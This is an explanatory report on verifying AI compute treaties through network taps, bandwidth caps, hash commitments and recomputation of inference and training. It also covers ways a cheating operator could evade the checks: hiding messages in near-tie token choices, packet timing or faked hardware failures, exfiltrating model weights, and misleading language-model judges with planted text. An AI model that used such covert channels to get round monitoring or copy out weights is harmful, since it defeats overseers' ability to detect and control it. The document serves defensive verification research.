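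The order of events could be more informative than any one transfer. A verifier might observe tens of terabytes arriving, then weeks in which the accelerators draw full power but few answers leave, then a file the size of a large model going out. Lawful work could explain each of these, and an operator running internal coding agents might produce most of the sequence by accident. The sequence would therefore be a good reason to question the operator, but not enough to support an accusation. If the tap also fingerprinted the outgoing file, the verifier could check whether it matched a model the operator had declared.

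An operator can also avoid leaving this evidence by keeping the checkpoints in the building and using the secret model there.

### Limits on outgoing data

At least one large developer already restricts outgoing traffic, though it does so to prevent theft of model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Because the weights are so large, a thief who has broken into the system still has to get terabytes out through a narrow connection, and the security system can block a flow that looks unusual.

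Anthropic called these controls preliminary when it announced them, and published no figure for the limit. It hoped to lower the limit until a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed. It also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of making its staff find out what data was leaving their systems and why. A verifier would need the same information about a facility before it could call any transfer unusual.

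Such a limit is much safer when it applies separately to each group of machines that holds the weights than when it applies to the whole building. A thief who took only 1 percent of the 600 Gb/s leaving Cankaya's data center would have a 2-terabyte model in 44 minutes. Taking 1 percent of the traffic from a single 256-GPU pod, the thief would need 24 days, and would have to control all of the nearly 800 pods to finish in 44 minutes.

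Anthropic runs the equipment that limits its outgoing data and wants it to work, while an operator under a treaty limit might want the equipment to fail. Anthropic also needs a permitted route for sending its models to the data centers that serve them, and a cheating operator would use that route. The limit covers only outgoing data, so it would not slow an incoming dataset.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that treaties could also make use of security strong enough to keep a model's weights from leaving one data center. Every copy of the model would then run there, so a verifier could monitor all its use by watching that one place. This would help with agreements that cover inference, where the main difficulty is knowing about every copy.

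### Gradients between sites

When two data centers train one model together, they have to exchange gradients at every step. NVIDIA describes the usual method, which keeps most of the traffic off the long links:

1. Inside each site, a reduce-scatter adds up the gradients and leaves each accelerator with one piece of the local sum.
2. Accelerators holding the same piece at different sites combine their sums in an all-reduce.
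3. Inside each site, an all-gather distributes the finished result.

Only step 2 uses the links between sites. With two sites, each sends one full gradient and receives one. For a trillion-weight model with two-byte numbers and ten-second steps, that is

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10 seconds = 200 gigabytes per second, or 1.6 Tb/s,

in each direction. Cankaya's whole data center sends its chatbot users about a third as much and receives about 1/145 as much. The incoming traffic is therefore the clearer sign, since hardly anything else in a chatbot service would bring so much data into the building, hour after hour.

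The links also need spare capacity, or the accelerators would sit idle waiting for the gradients. To add no more than 5 percent to each step, the exchange has to finish in half a second, which takes 32 Tb/s. Software that sends the gradients in chunks during the backward pass can work with less, down to the 1.6 Tb/s average if the exchange overlaps completely with computation.

The 5 percent comes from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which analyzes a much larger hypothetical case, with 23 data centers near gas power plants in the eastern United States connected by a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. Together they have 3.7 million GPUs and 10 gigawatts of power. They train a model with 72 trillion weights, and each step takes about five seconds. Each gradient is 1.15 petabits, so finishing the exchange in a quarter of a second requires 6 petabits per second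 in both directions between neighboring sites, which is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic. Distance is a minor problem because light travels the whole ring in only 24 milliseconds.

The network would need about 120 pairs of fibers and cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, excluding chips. Cost is therefore unlikely to discourage companies from training across sites. Epoch AI still expects them to prefer one large campus as long as it can get enough power, because a single site is simpler and more reliable.

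In this example the links would be busy for about 0.19 seconds in every five seconds. A meter that averaged over several minutes would show them about 4 percent full, so they would look overbuilt. Koley and Singh report that Google now measures traffic inside its data centers at intervals of less than a millisecond, because the usual 30-second readings miss very short bursts.

### What operators have built

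The best-documented example of training across buildings is Meta's. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, which Meta has run since it pretrained Llama 4. Tensor, sequence and expert parallelism stay within one part of a building, and pipeline parallelism runs between parts of the same building. Only data parallelism, which accounts for 11.3 percent of all traffic, crosses between buildings. The links between buildings have between an eighth and a third of the bandwidth available inside.

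In a building with 30,000 GPUs at 400 Gb/s each, an eighth of their combined speed is still 1.5 petabits per second. The same GPUs would send about 90 Gb/s to chatbot users. If a verifier treats each building as a separate facility, these links cross its edge, and tapping the edge becomes much more expensive. Cankaya allowed 60 Tb/s for a data center of 200,000 GPUs. At his prices, fully capturing 1.5 petabits per second would cost about $22 million for a building worth roughly $1.4 billion, or 1.6 percent of its value instead of 0.01 percent. Drawing the boundary around the whole campus would avoid this expense but leave much more training capacity inside the boundary.

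Gradients may not remain the main traffic between buildings. Li and colleagues found that as a mixture-of-experts model gets more experts, its gradients grow so large that using pipeline parallelism across the long links becomes faster. The sites then exchange activations and their gradients many times per step. This traffic still runs in both directions, but a verifier looking for one large exchange per step would miss it.

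They also considered only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, so that Meta's model developers wouldn't have another possible cause to investigate when something went wrong. This is a commercial reason to build large links instead of relying on lossy compression, and it makes honest training across sites easier to recognize.

NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometers away in Ashburn, Virginia. Training ran at over 96 percent of the speed of a single site. Assuming two-byte gradients and ten-second steps, each half would have sent about 540 Gb/s, more than 100 times what the same number of GPUs would send while serving a chatbot.

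According to Epoch AI, Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several buildings that were close together. Google Cloud claims that its newer Virgo network can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites, but Google has not said that it trained a model on a million chips.

Microsoft's two Fairwater data centers, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fiber network that lets them work on a single training job. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that general cloud traffic doesn't share this network. This separation would make the network's traffic much easier to interpret.

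Internet2, which runs a network for American universities, is building another with an unnamed industry partner. Deaton, one of its vice presidents, reports that the first link carries 57.6 Tb/s between two data centers 300 kilometers apart. The full network is to connect five US locations over 3,400 kilometers, with more than 138 Tb/s in total. If the first link carries 57.6 Tb/s in each direction, the two data centers could exchange the gradient of a trillion-weight model in 0.28 seconds.

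Smaller companies can now buy the equipment for such links. NVIDIA sells Spectrum-XGS, a version of its Ethernet products for joining distant data centers, and claims that it makes collective operations between sites 1.9 times faster. The cloud company CoreWeave was among the first customers, according to CRN's *Nvidia*. The network company DriveNets (2026) reports joining two clusters 52 miles apart at 111.2 Tb/s and calls this the first commercial deployment of its kind. That seems to conflict with what Meta and Microsoft had already built, though DriveNets may mean the first that a supplier has sold to a customer.

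### Capacity and intent

A very fast private link shows that an operator wants two sites to work closely together, but training is only one possible reason. NVIDIA markets connections between data centers for training and for inference split between sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that Fairwater should handle a changing mix of work, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. An agreement might restrict some of these uses and allow others.

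Inference alone could fill a link of this size. Moonshot's scheme for processing prompts in one data center and generating the answers in another sends an average of 13 Gb/s of KV cache from 32 GPUs. With 100,000 GPUs processing prompts, that would be about 41 Tb/s, more than the 32 Tb/s at which two sites can train a trillion-weight model with little waiting. An operator could therefore honestly explain almost any link built so far as serving inference.

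The traffic itself is better evidence. KV caches mostly flow from the site that processes prompts to the site that generates answers, and backups flow to the archive. Gradients flow equally in both directions, in the same amount at every step, for weeks. If an operator declared that a link was for inference and a tap recorded 1.6 Tb/s each way at all hours, the declaration would be hard to believe. The operator could disguise the pattern by padding the lighter direction of ordinary links, but doing this on many links would be expensive, and the operator would have to explain it.

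A slow link sets a useful limit on ordinary training. Epoch AI calculates that a 10 Gb/s business internet connection could carry the gradients of a model with at most 560 million weights in under a second. This limit does not apply to low-communication training, which Google used to train a 12-billion-weight model over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s.

### Evidence from outside the building

Some of these links are visible without entering a data center. Long cables usually run underground along highways, so a new route involves permits, landowners and months of digging. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that a secret network of data centers would need so much fiber that governments could easily track its construction. Analysts at SemiAnalysis have already mapped three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs and Omaha, and a fourth about 50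 miles away. They report that Google is giving sites in the area faster fiber connections.

However, the construction of fiber doesn't reliably show how it is used. Microsoft built some of the fiber for its AI network but repurposed the rest, which it had bought years earlier. Counting fibers also isn't enough to determine a link's speed, which depends on the equipment as well. Internet2 needed only one pair of fibers for its 57.6 Tb/s because its equipment used the fiber's whole available spectrum.

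New cables also serve many customers. *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) reports that the fiber company Zayo will build more than 8,000 miles of fiber with Nvidia as an early customer and sell the remaining capacity to others. A satellite image of the digging wouldn't show which customers will use which strands.

Published fiber mileages can also mislead, because they may count each strand in a cable separately. Zayo reports 32 million fiber miles in 224,000 miles of cable routes, an average of about 143 strands per route. Microsoft says it added 120,000 fiber miles in a year. If it counts the same way and its cables have about as many strands, that is only around 840 miles of route, slightly more than the distance between its two Fairwater sites.

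Carriers' records could be more precise, but what they contain depends on what the carrier sells. A carrier that supplies a working connection knows its speed and can usually measure its traffic. If the customer leases bare fiber strands and attaches its own equipment, the carrier knows only the route and the number of strands, and nothing about the data. Large operators tend to lease bare fiber or own their own, so the records would be least useful for the companies it is most important to monitor. Under a treaty between rival states, the state being checked would also control the carriers.

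Cloud companies know more about their customers than carriers do. According to Transformer, cloud companies collect data on how much computing each customer does and how much traffic it produces. If governments required them to share this data, a developer would find it harder to hide a large training run by dividing it among several providers. This would help a domestic regulator, but it would not help detect training by a state that owns its chips.

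Scher and Thiergart are less confident than Transformer that outsiders would find secret data centers. They prefer tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, partly because distributed training lets many small sites train a model together.

Network taps would miss data that arrives by road. The 60 terabytes of training text fit on two 30-terabyte hard disks, and a 2-terabyte model fits on a drive the size of a thumb. A petabyte needs 34 such hard disks, and a van delivering that much every day would match a 93 Gb/s link. Even the 22.5 petabytes of video would fit in a truck. Couriers are too slow for ordinary gradient exchanges, which have to finish within seconds, but they could carry everything else that a single-site training run needs from outside. The verifier would therefore have to search people and vehicles at the doors and check the disks inside newly delivered servers.

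## Recording fingerprints of traffic and recomputing the work

The volume and timing of traffic can suggest that a pod is serving users but can't establish which model wrote the answers. Hash commitments let a verifier check this without reading the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint of data (256 bits with SHA-256, a common choice). Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. Once a tap has sent the verifier a hash of some traffic, the operator can't pass off different data as that traffic, even though the verifier hasn't seen it.

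The operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to put the matching data into a sealed facility. Computers there rerun the declared work and report whether they get the same result.

### One request through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for the links between a data center and the outside world. If a user asks a chatbot for a recipe, for example, the company decrypts the question when it reaches the data center, then sends it through the gateway to the accelerators.

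Some packet header fields can hold almost any number, so either party could hide messages in them. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that neither party controls. To produce one, each party's device picks a number and sends the other device a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The hashes prevent either device from changing its number after learning the other's. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals hidden in their timing.

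A processor that the verifier relies on hashes the payload and sends the hash to the verifier over a separate fiber. A splitter on that fiber gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. The operator can compare this with hashes of its own copy of the traffic, to check that the processor isn't also sending out secrets. The operator also receives and retransmits the hashes with its own device, to remove any signal in their timing or in the light itself. Because that device could alter the hashes, another splitter returns its output to the verifier's processor for comparison. The only parts that both parties have to trust are the simple optical ones.

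The answer leaves by the same route, and the gateway hashes it too. Both parties record when each hash arrives. In his system overview, Cankaya prefers this to timestamps from the tap, because their last digits could carry hidden information.

The gateway hashes packets in groups of fixed size, regardless of where answers begin or end. Suppose a group has 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator therefore keeps an index of which requests each hash covers. The verifier doesn't have to trust the index, because the sealed facility can rebuild the packets and hash them again.

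Hashing packets in very small groups would endanger users' privacy. If each hash covered one token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could recover ordinary text within a month if each hash covered up to about seven tokens. Hashing 100 packets together removes this danger.

Storage is affordable for external traffic. "Network Taps for Detecting Large-Scale AI Training" estimates that 100,000 GPUs send 40 gigabytes per second if every token has its own 200-byte record. A year of this traffic would take up 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 disks of 28 terabytes, costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. It is also a large overestimate, because software can rebuild the packaging around each token from a template. At four bytes per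 token, the year's output would take up only 25 petabytes.

### In the sealed facility

When the verifier challenges a hash, the operator supplies the stored packets, the index entry and the details of how the job ran. The facility hashes the packets again. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, the operator fails the challenge. Otherwise the facility runs the prompt through the declared model and compares the answers.

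Cankaya would build the facility from at least three small clusters with different suppliers. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. All the clusters receive the same data, and the facility releases a result only if their outputs match. The facility would ideally be inside the operator's building, so that secret data never leaves, even in encrypted form. If the check succeeds, the facility releases only the hashes it checked.

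The heavy computation needs fast chips, which neither party can inspect fully. Cankaya proposes that a simple trusted computer give the fast chip the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed output. A compromised chip then can't fake a match, because it doesn't have the output it would need to copy.

### How many records to check

If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

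1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 0.1 percent of the records false and 3,200 checks, this gives

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96, or 96 percent.

The number of checks depends on how small a violation the verifier wants to find, not on the size of the data center. Finding a violating share of 0.01 percent with the same probability takes 32,000 checks.

Whether 0.1 percent is small enough depends on the agreement. In a data center with 200,000 accelerators, it corresponds to the work of 200 of them, if every record represents the same amount of computation. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, those 200 could perform 2.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, about a fifteenth of the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported for training its largest Llama 3 model. But an operator who cheated at that rate all year would have to pass every audit. If the verifier made 3,200 new checks each month, the chance of going undetected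 for even two months in a row would be under 0.2 percent.

The formula also assumes that the rerun in each check always detects a false record and never fails a true one. If checks detected only half of the false records, the verifier would need twice as many checks. If they wrongly failed one true record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would produce about three false accusations.

### Why a rerun can give different text

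Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it processes together (the batch size).

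These tiny differences can change a word, and the model then generates every later word from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

Their method gives the verifier the operator's random seed, the number that determines every random choice made in generating the answer. The verifier runs the prompt and the recorded answer through the model together, rather than generating a new answer, and checks which token the seed should have produced at each position. One changed token therefore doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. This is typically three to five times as fast as generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

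More than 98 percent of the tokens matched. Most of the others were near-ties between two or three candidates, as expected from rounding. An operator who used the wrong model or lower-precision arithmetic would cause more and larger mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues could detect a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens. This matters for a treaty because an operator who declared the full model but served a compressed one could free some chips for hidden work.

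The method was weaker when the verifier had to accept honest answers from several types of GPU. For one mixture-of-experts model, the standard score then couldn't reliably detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. Giving more weight to rare, large differences restored most of the performance. An agreement could also avoid much of the problem by requiring the operator to record which hardware and software handled each request.

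### What could still leave in a model's answers

As long as the verifier has to tolerate near-ties between tokens, an operator could hide a message in ordinary answers by choosing between them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied the same problem for a company that fears a thief has taken over its servers. They calculated that for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, the tokens their test would accept could carry less than 0.5 percent as much information as unchecked text, so stealing a model this way would take more than 200 times as long.

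A token chosen freely from that model's vocabulary carries about 17 bits, and 0.5 percent of that is roughly 0.1 bits. Cankaya and colleagues apply this figure to a data center with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second, or 40 Mb/s.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the data center in under three days. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, a model of the same size would take over 200 days, but they assume about a terabyte of traffic a day. The data center would produce more than 70 times as much text, even if each token is counted as only 17 bits.

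The 40 Mb/s estimate is a worst case because it assumes that the operator manipulates every answer and that all the GPUs are serving users, which would leave none to produce the hidden results the operator wants to send out. If half the GPUs did hidden work, the capacity would fall to 20 Mb/s, and the verifier could ask why the data center produced only half the expected text. Small results are a bigger concern than whole models. At full capacity, sending a secret four-kilobyte answer would take less than a thousandth of a second.

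| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens in answers | 40 Mb/s for 200,000 GPUs | Make reruns exact, or add noise that drowns out the rounding |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 2 kb/s for a 100 Gb/s link | Send a fixed number per connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high, but not estimated | Impose a fixed order |
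| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day for 200,000 GPUs | Check for unusual failure rates |

Tightening the test for suspicious tokens causes more false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues' abstract gives a false-positive rate of 1 percent, while their list of contributions gives 0.01 percent. If the lower rate applies to single tokens, 250 honest answers of 500 tokens each would still contain about 12 wrongly flagged tokens. Rinberg and colleagues left open how a security team should combine such flags.

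*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) shows why that choice matters. On four open models, honest reruns differed in 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens and in 41 to 87 percent of whole answers. An alarm that went off at the first token in Rinberg and colleagues' most serious category flagged nearly every honest stream of 250 answers. The paper's own test collects evidence over many answers and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent. It raised none on honest traffic but missed some very slow leaks by an attacker who knew the random seeds. That case is the relevant one for a treaty, because an operator would know its own seeds.

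The most promising remedy is to make the rerun exact. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two runs give bit-for-bit identical results if they use the same type of chip, software, number format, division of the model among chips and batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to log one extra number for each pass through the model. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finish, but an operator could avoid such software.

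The verifier may not need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and it reproduced a full pass through a four-billion-weight model. The program is a proof of concept that he hasn't optimized for speed, so rerunning a much larger model this way could be slow.

Exact reruns could also expose hidden work. If an operator adds undeclared requests to a batch, the larger batch usually changes the rounding of the declared answers, so the rerun no longer matches. The check can miss hidden work, because in Cankaya's tests some batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size stopped affecting the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

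### Checking gradients and KV caches

The gateway covers only external links, and Cankaya and colleagues leave internal taps for later work. But the sealed facility could check random samples from the compute fabric in much the same way.

If a tap samples part of a KV cache, and the operator's label gives the model, the layer and the user's prompt, the facility can run the prompt through the declared model up to that layer and compare the result with the sample. For a model that uses 37 billion weights per token, a 10,000-token prompt takes only about 7.4 × 10^14 operations, or roughly two seconds on one accelerator.

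A gradient takes more work, because it depends on the training text and on the weights at that exact step. Suppose 32 copies of a 671-billion-parameter model train on 128 accelerators each, with ten-second steps. Rerunning one step takes

4,096 accelerators × 10 seconds = 40,960 accelerator-seconds,

or about 11 accelerator-hours. Some samples need less. In a ring all-reduce, a piece captured in the first round reflects only one copy's share of the text, so the facility has to rerun only a thirty-second of the step. Checking 300 samples would take at most 3,400 accelerator-hours, about 0.1 percent of what the training run uses in a month.

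Recovering the old weights is harder. The full training state takes up about 9.4 terabytes, and saving it at every step would require 81 petabytes of storage a day. If the operator saved it once an hour, the facility would have to rerun 180 steps on average to reach the sampled one. Checking 300 samples would then take about a fifth as much computation as the month's training. The operator could use much less computation by holding the last few states in memory and saving one to disk only when the tap reports that it has taken a sample. Telling the operator at that point does no harm, because the tap already has the data.

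Storing all the internal traffic would be too expensive. At an average load of 4 percent, the links between pods in a data center with 200,000 GPUs would carry about 70 million terabytes a day. At the disk price that Cankaya and colleagues use, storing one day of traffic would cost about €1.2 billion, and storing a week of it would cost roughly as much as the data center.

Hashing all this traffic would save the verifier from storing it, but the operator would still need the exact data behind every hash. The operator could regenerate that data when challenged, but only if the computation repeats bit for bit, because one wrong bit in a regenerated gradient gives a completely different hash. With a stored sample, the facility can allow for small rounding differences. Karvonen, Rinberg and Cankaya all ran their experiments on inference, so they provide no error rates for gradients under either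 approach.

### Whether states need this much detail

Researchers disagree about whether an agreement needs evidence of this kind. Cankaya thinks it does, because he considers total compute and the shares used for training and inference too coarse for the rules that states may want. His examples include requiring approval before anyone may use a model, banning uses such as fraud, and requiring models to reason in text that people can follow. He thinks the hardest violation to detect is an approved model doing forbidden work. Its traffic could match lawful traffic exactly in volume and timing, so only the content would reveal the violation.

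A verifier could also re-examine stored records later with better software, so a cheating operator would have to fool future methods as well as current ones. But judging what an answer was for is much harder than recomputing it. Cankaya suggests using language models to judge this and acknowledges that someone could plant text in the records to mislead them.

The case for simple limits is that they are cheap, private and probably ready sooner. A cap on traffic needs equipment that counts or slows data, plus inspectors who make sure nothing bypasses it. It doesn't need the operator's prompts, seeds or software versions.

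The sealed facility is a much greater risk to the operator. It would contain model weights and customers' conversations alongside computers that a rival built, and Cankaya says even a few leaked bits could matter. His open problems include how to install those computers, power them and send them instructions securely. States would also need a procedure for failed checks, since a mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip.

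Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the facility. They let an operator prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a pass through a 13-billion-weight model. Karvonen and colleagues consider such proofs impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. That estimate multiplies the time for one proof by the number of tokens, whereas Cankaya assumes one proof covers the whole answer. If he is right, about 30 GPUs could produce 3,200 proofs a day for a model of that size. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet made them reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly.

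Nobody has built the gateway at scale either. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues still called their proposal conceptual, though most of its parts exist separately. Their software simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 Gb/s. Other engineers have cleaned packet headers at that speed with a programmable switch, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Showing that the whole system can withstand a determined attack will be harder. Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting with one AI server, one gateway and one verification server.

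If states only want to limit the size of pretraining runs, building this whole system first would delay an agreement that caps and inspections could already partly support. Hashes would still help investigate suspicious traffic. If states want to control which models people use and for what, even a cap that works well can't replace information about the traffic's content. States could install caps first and start recording hashes as soon as the gateway works, even before the sealed facility is ready, provided that operators keep the data and the details needed to rerun the work.
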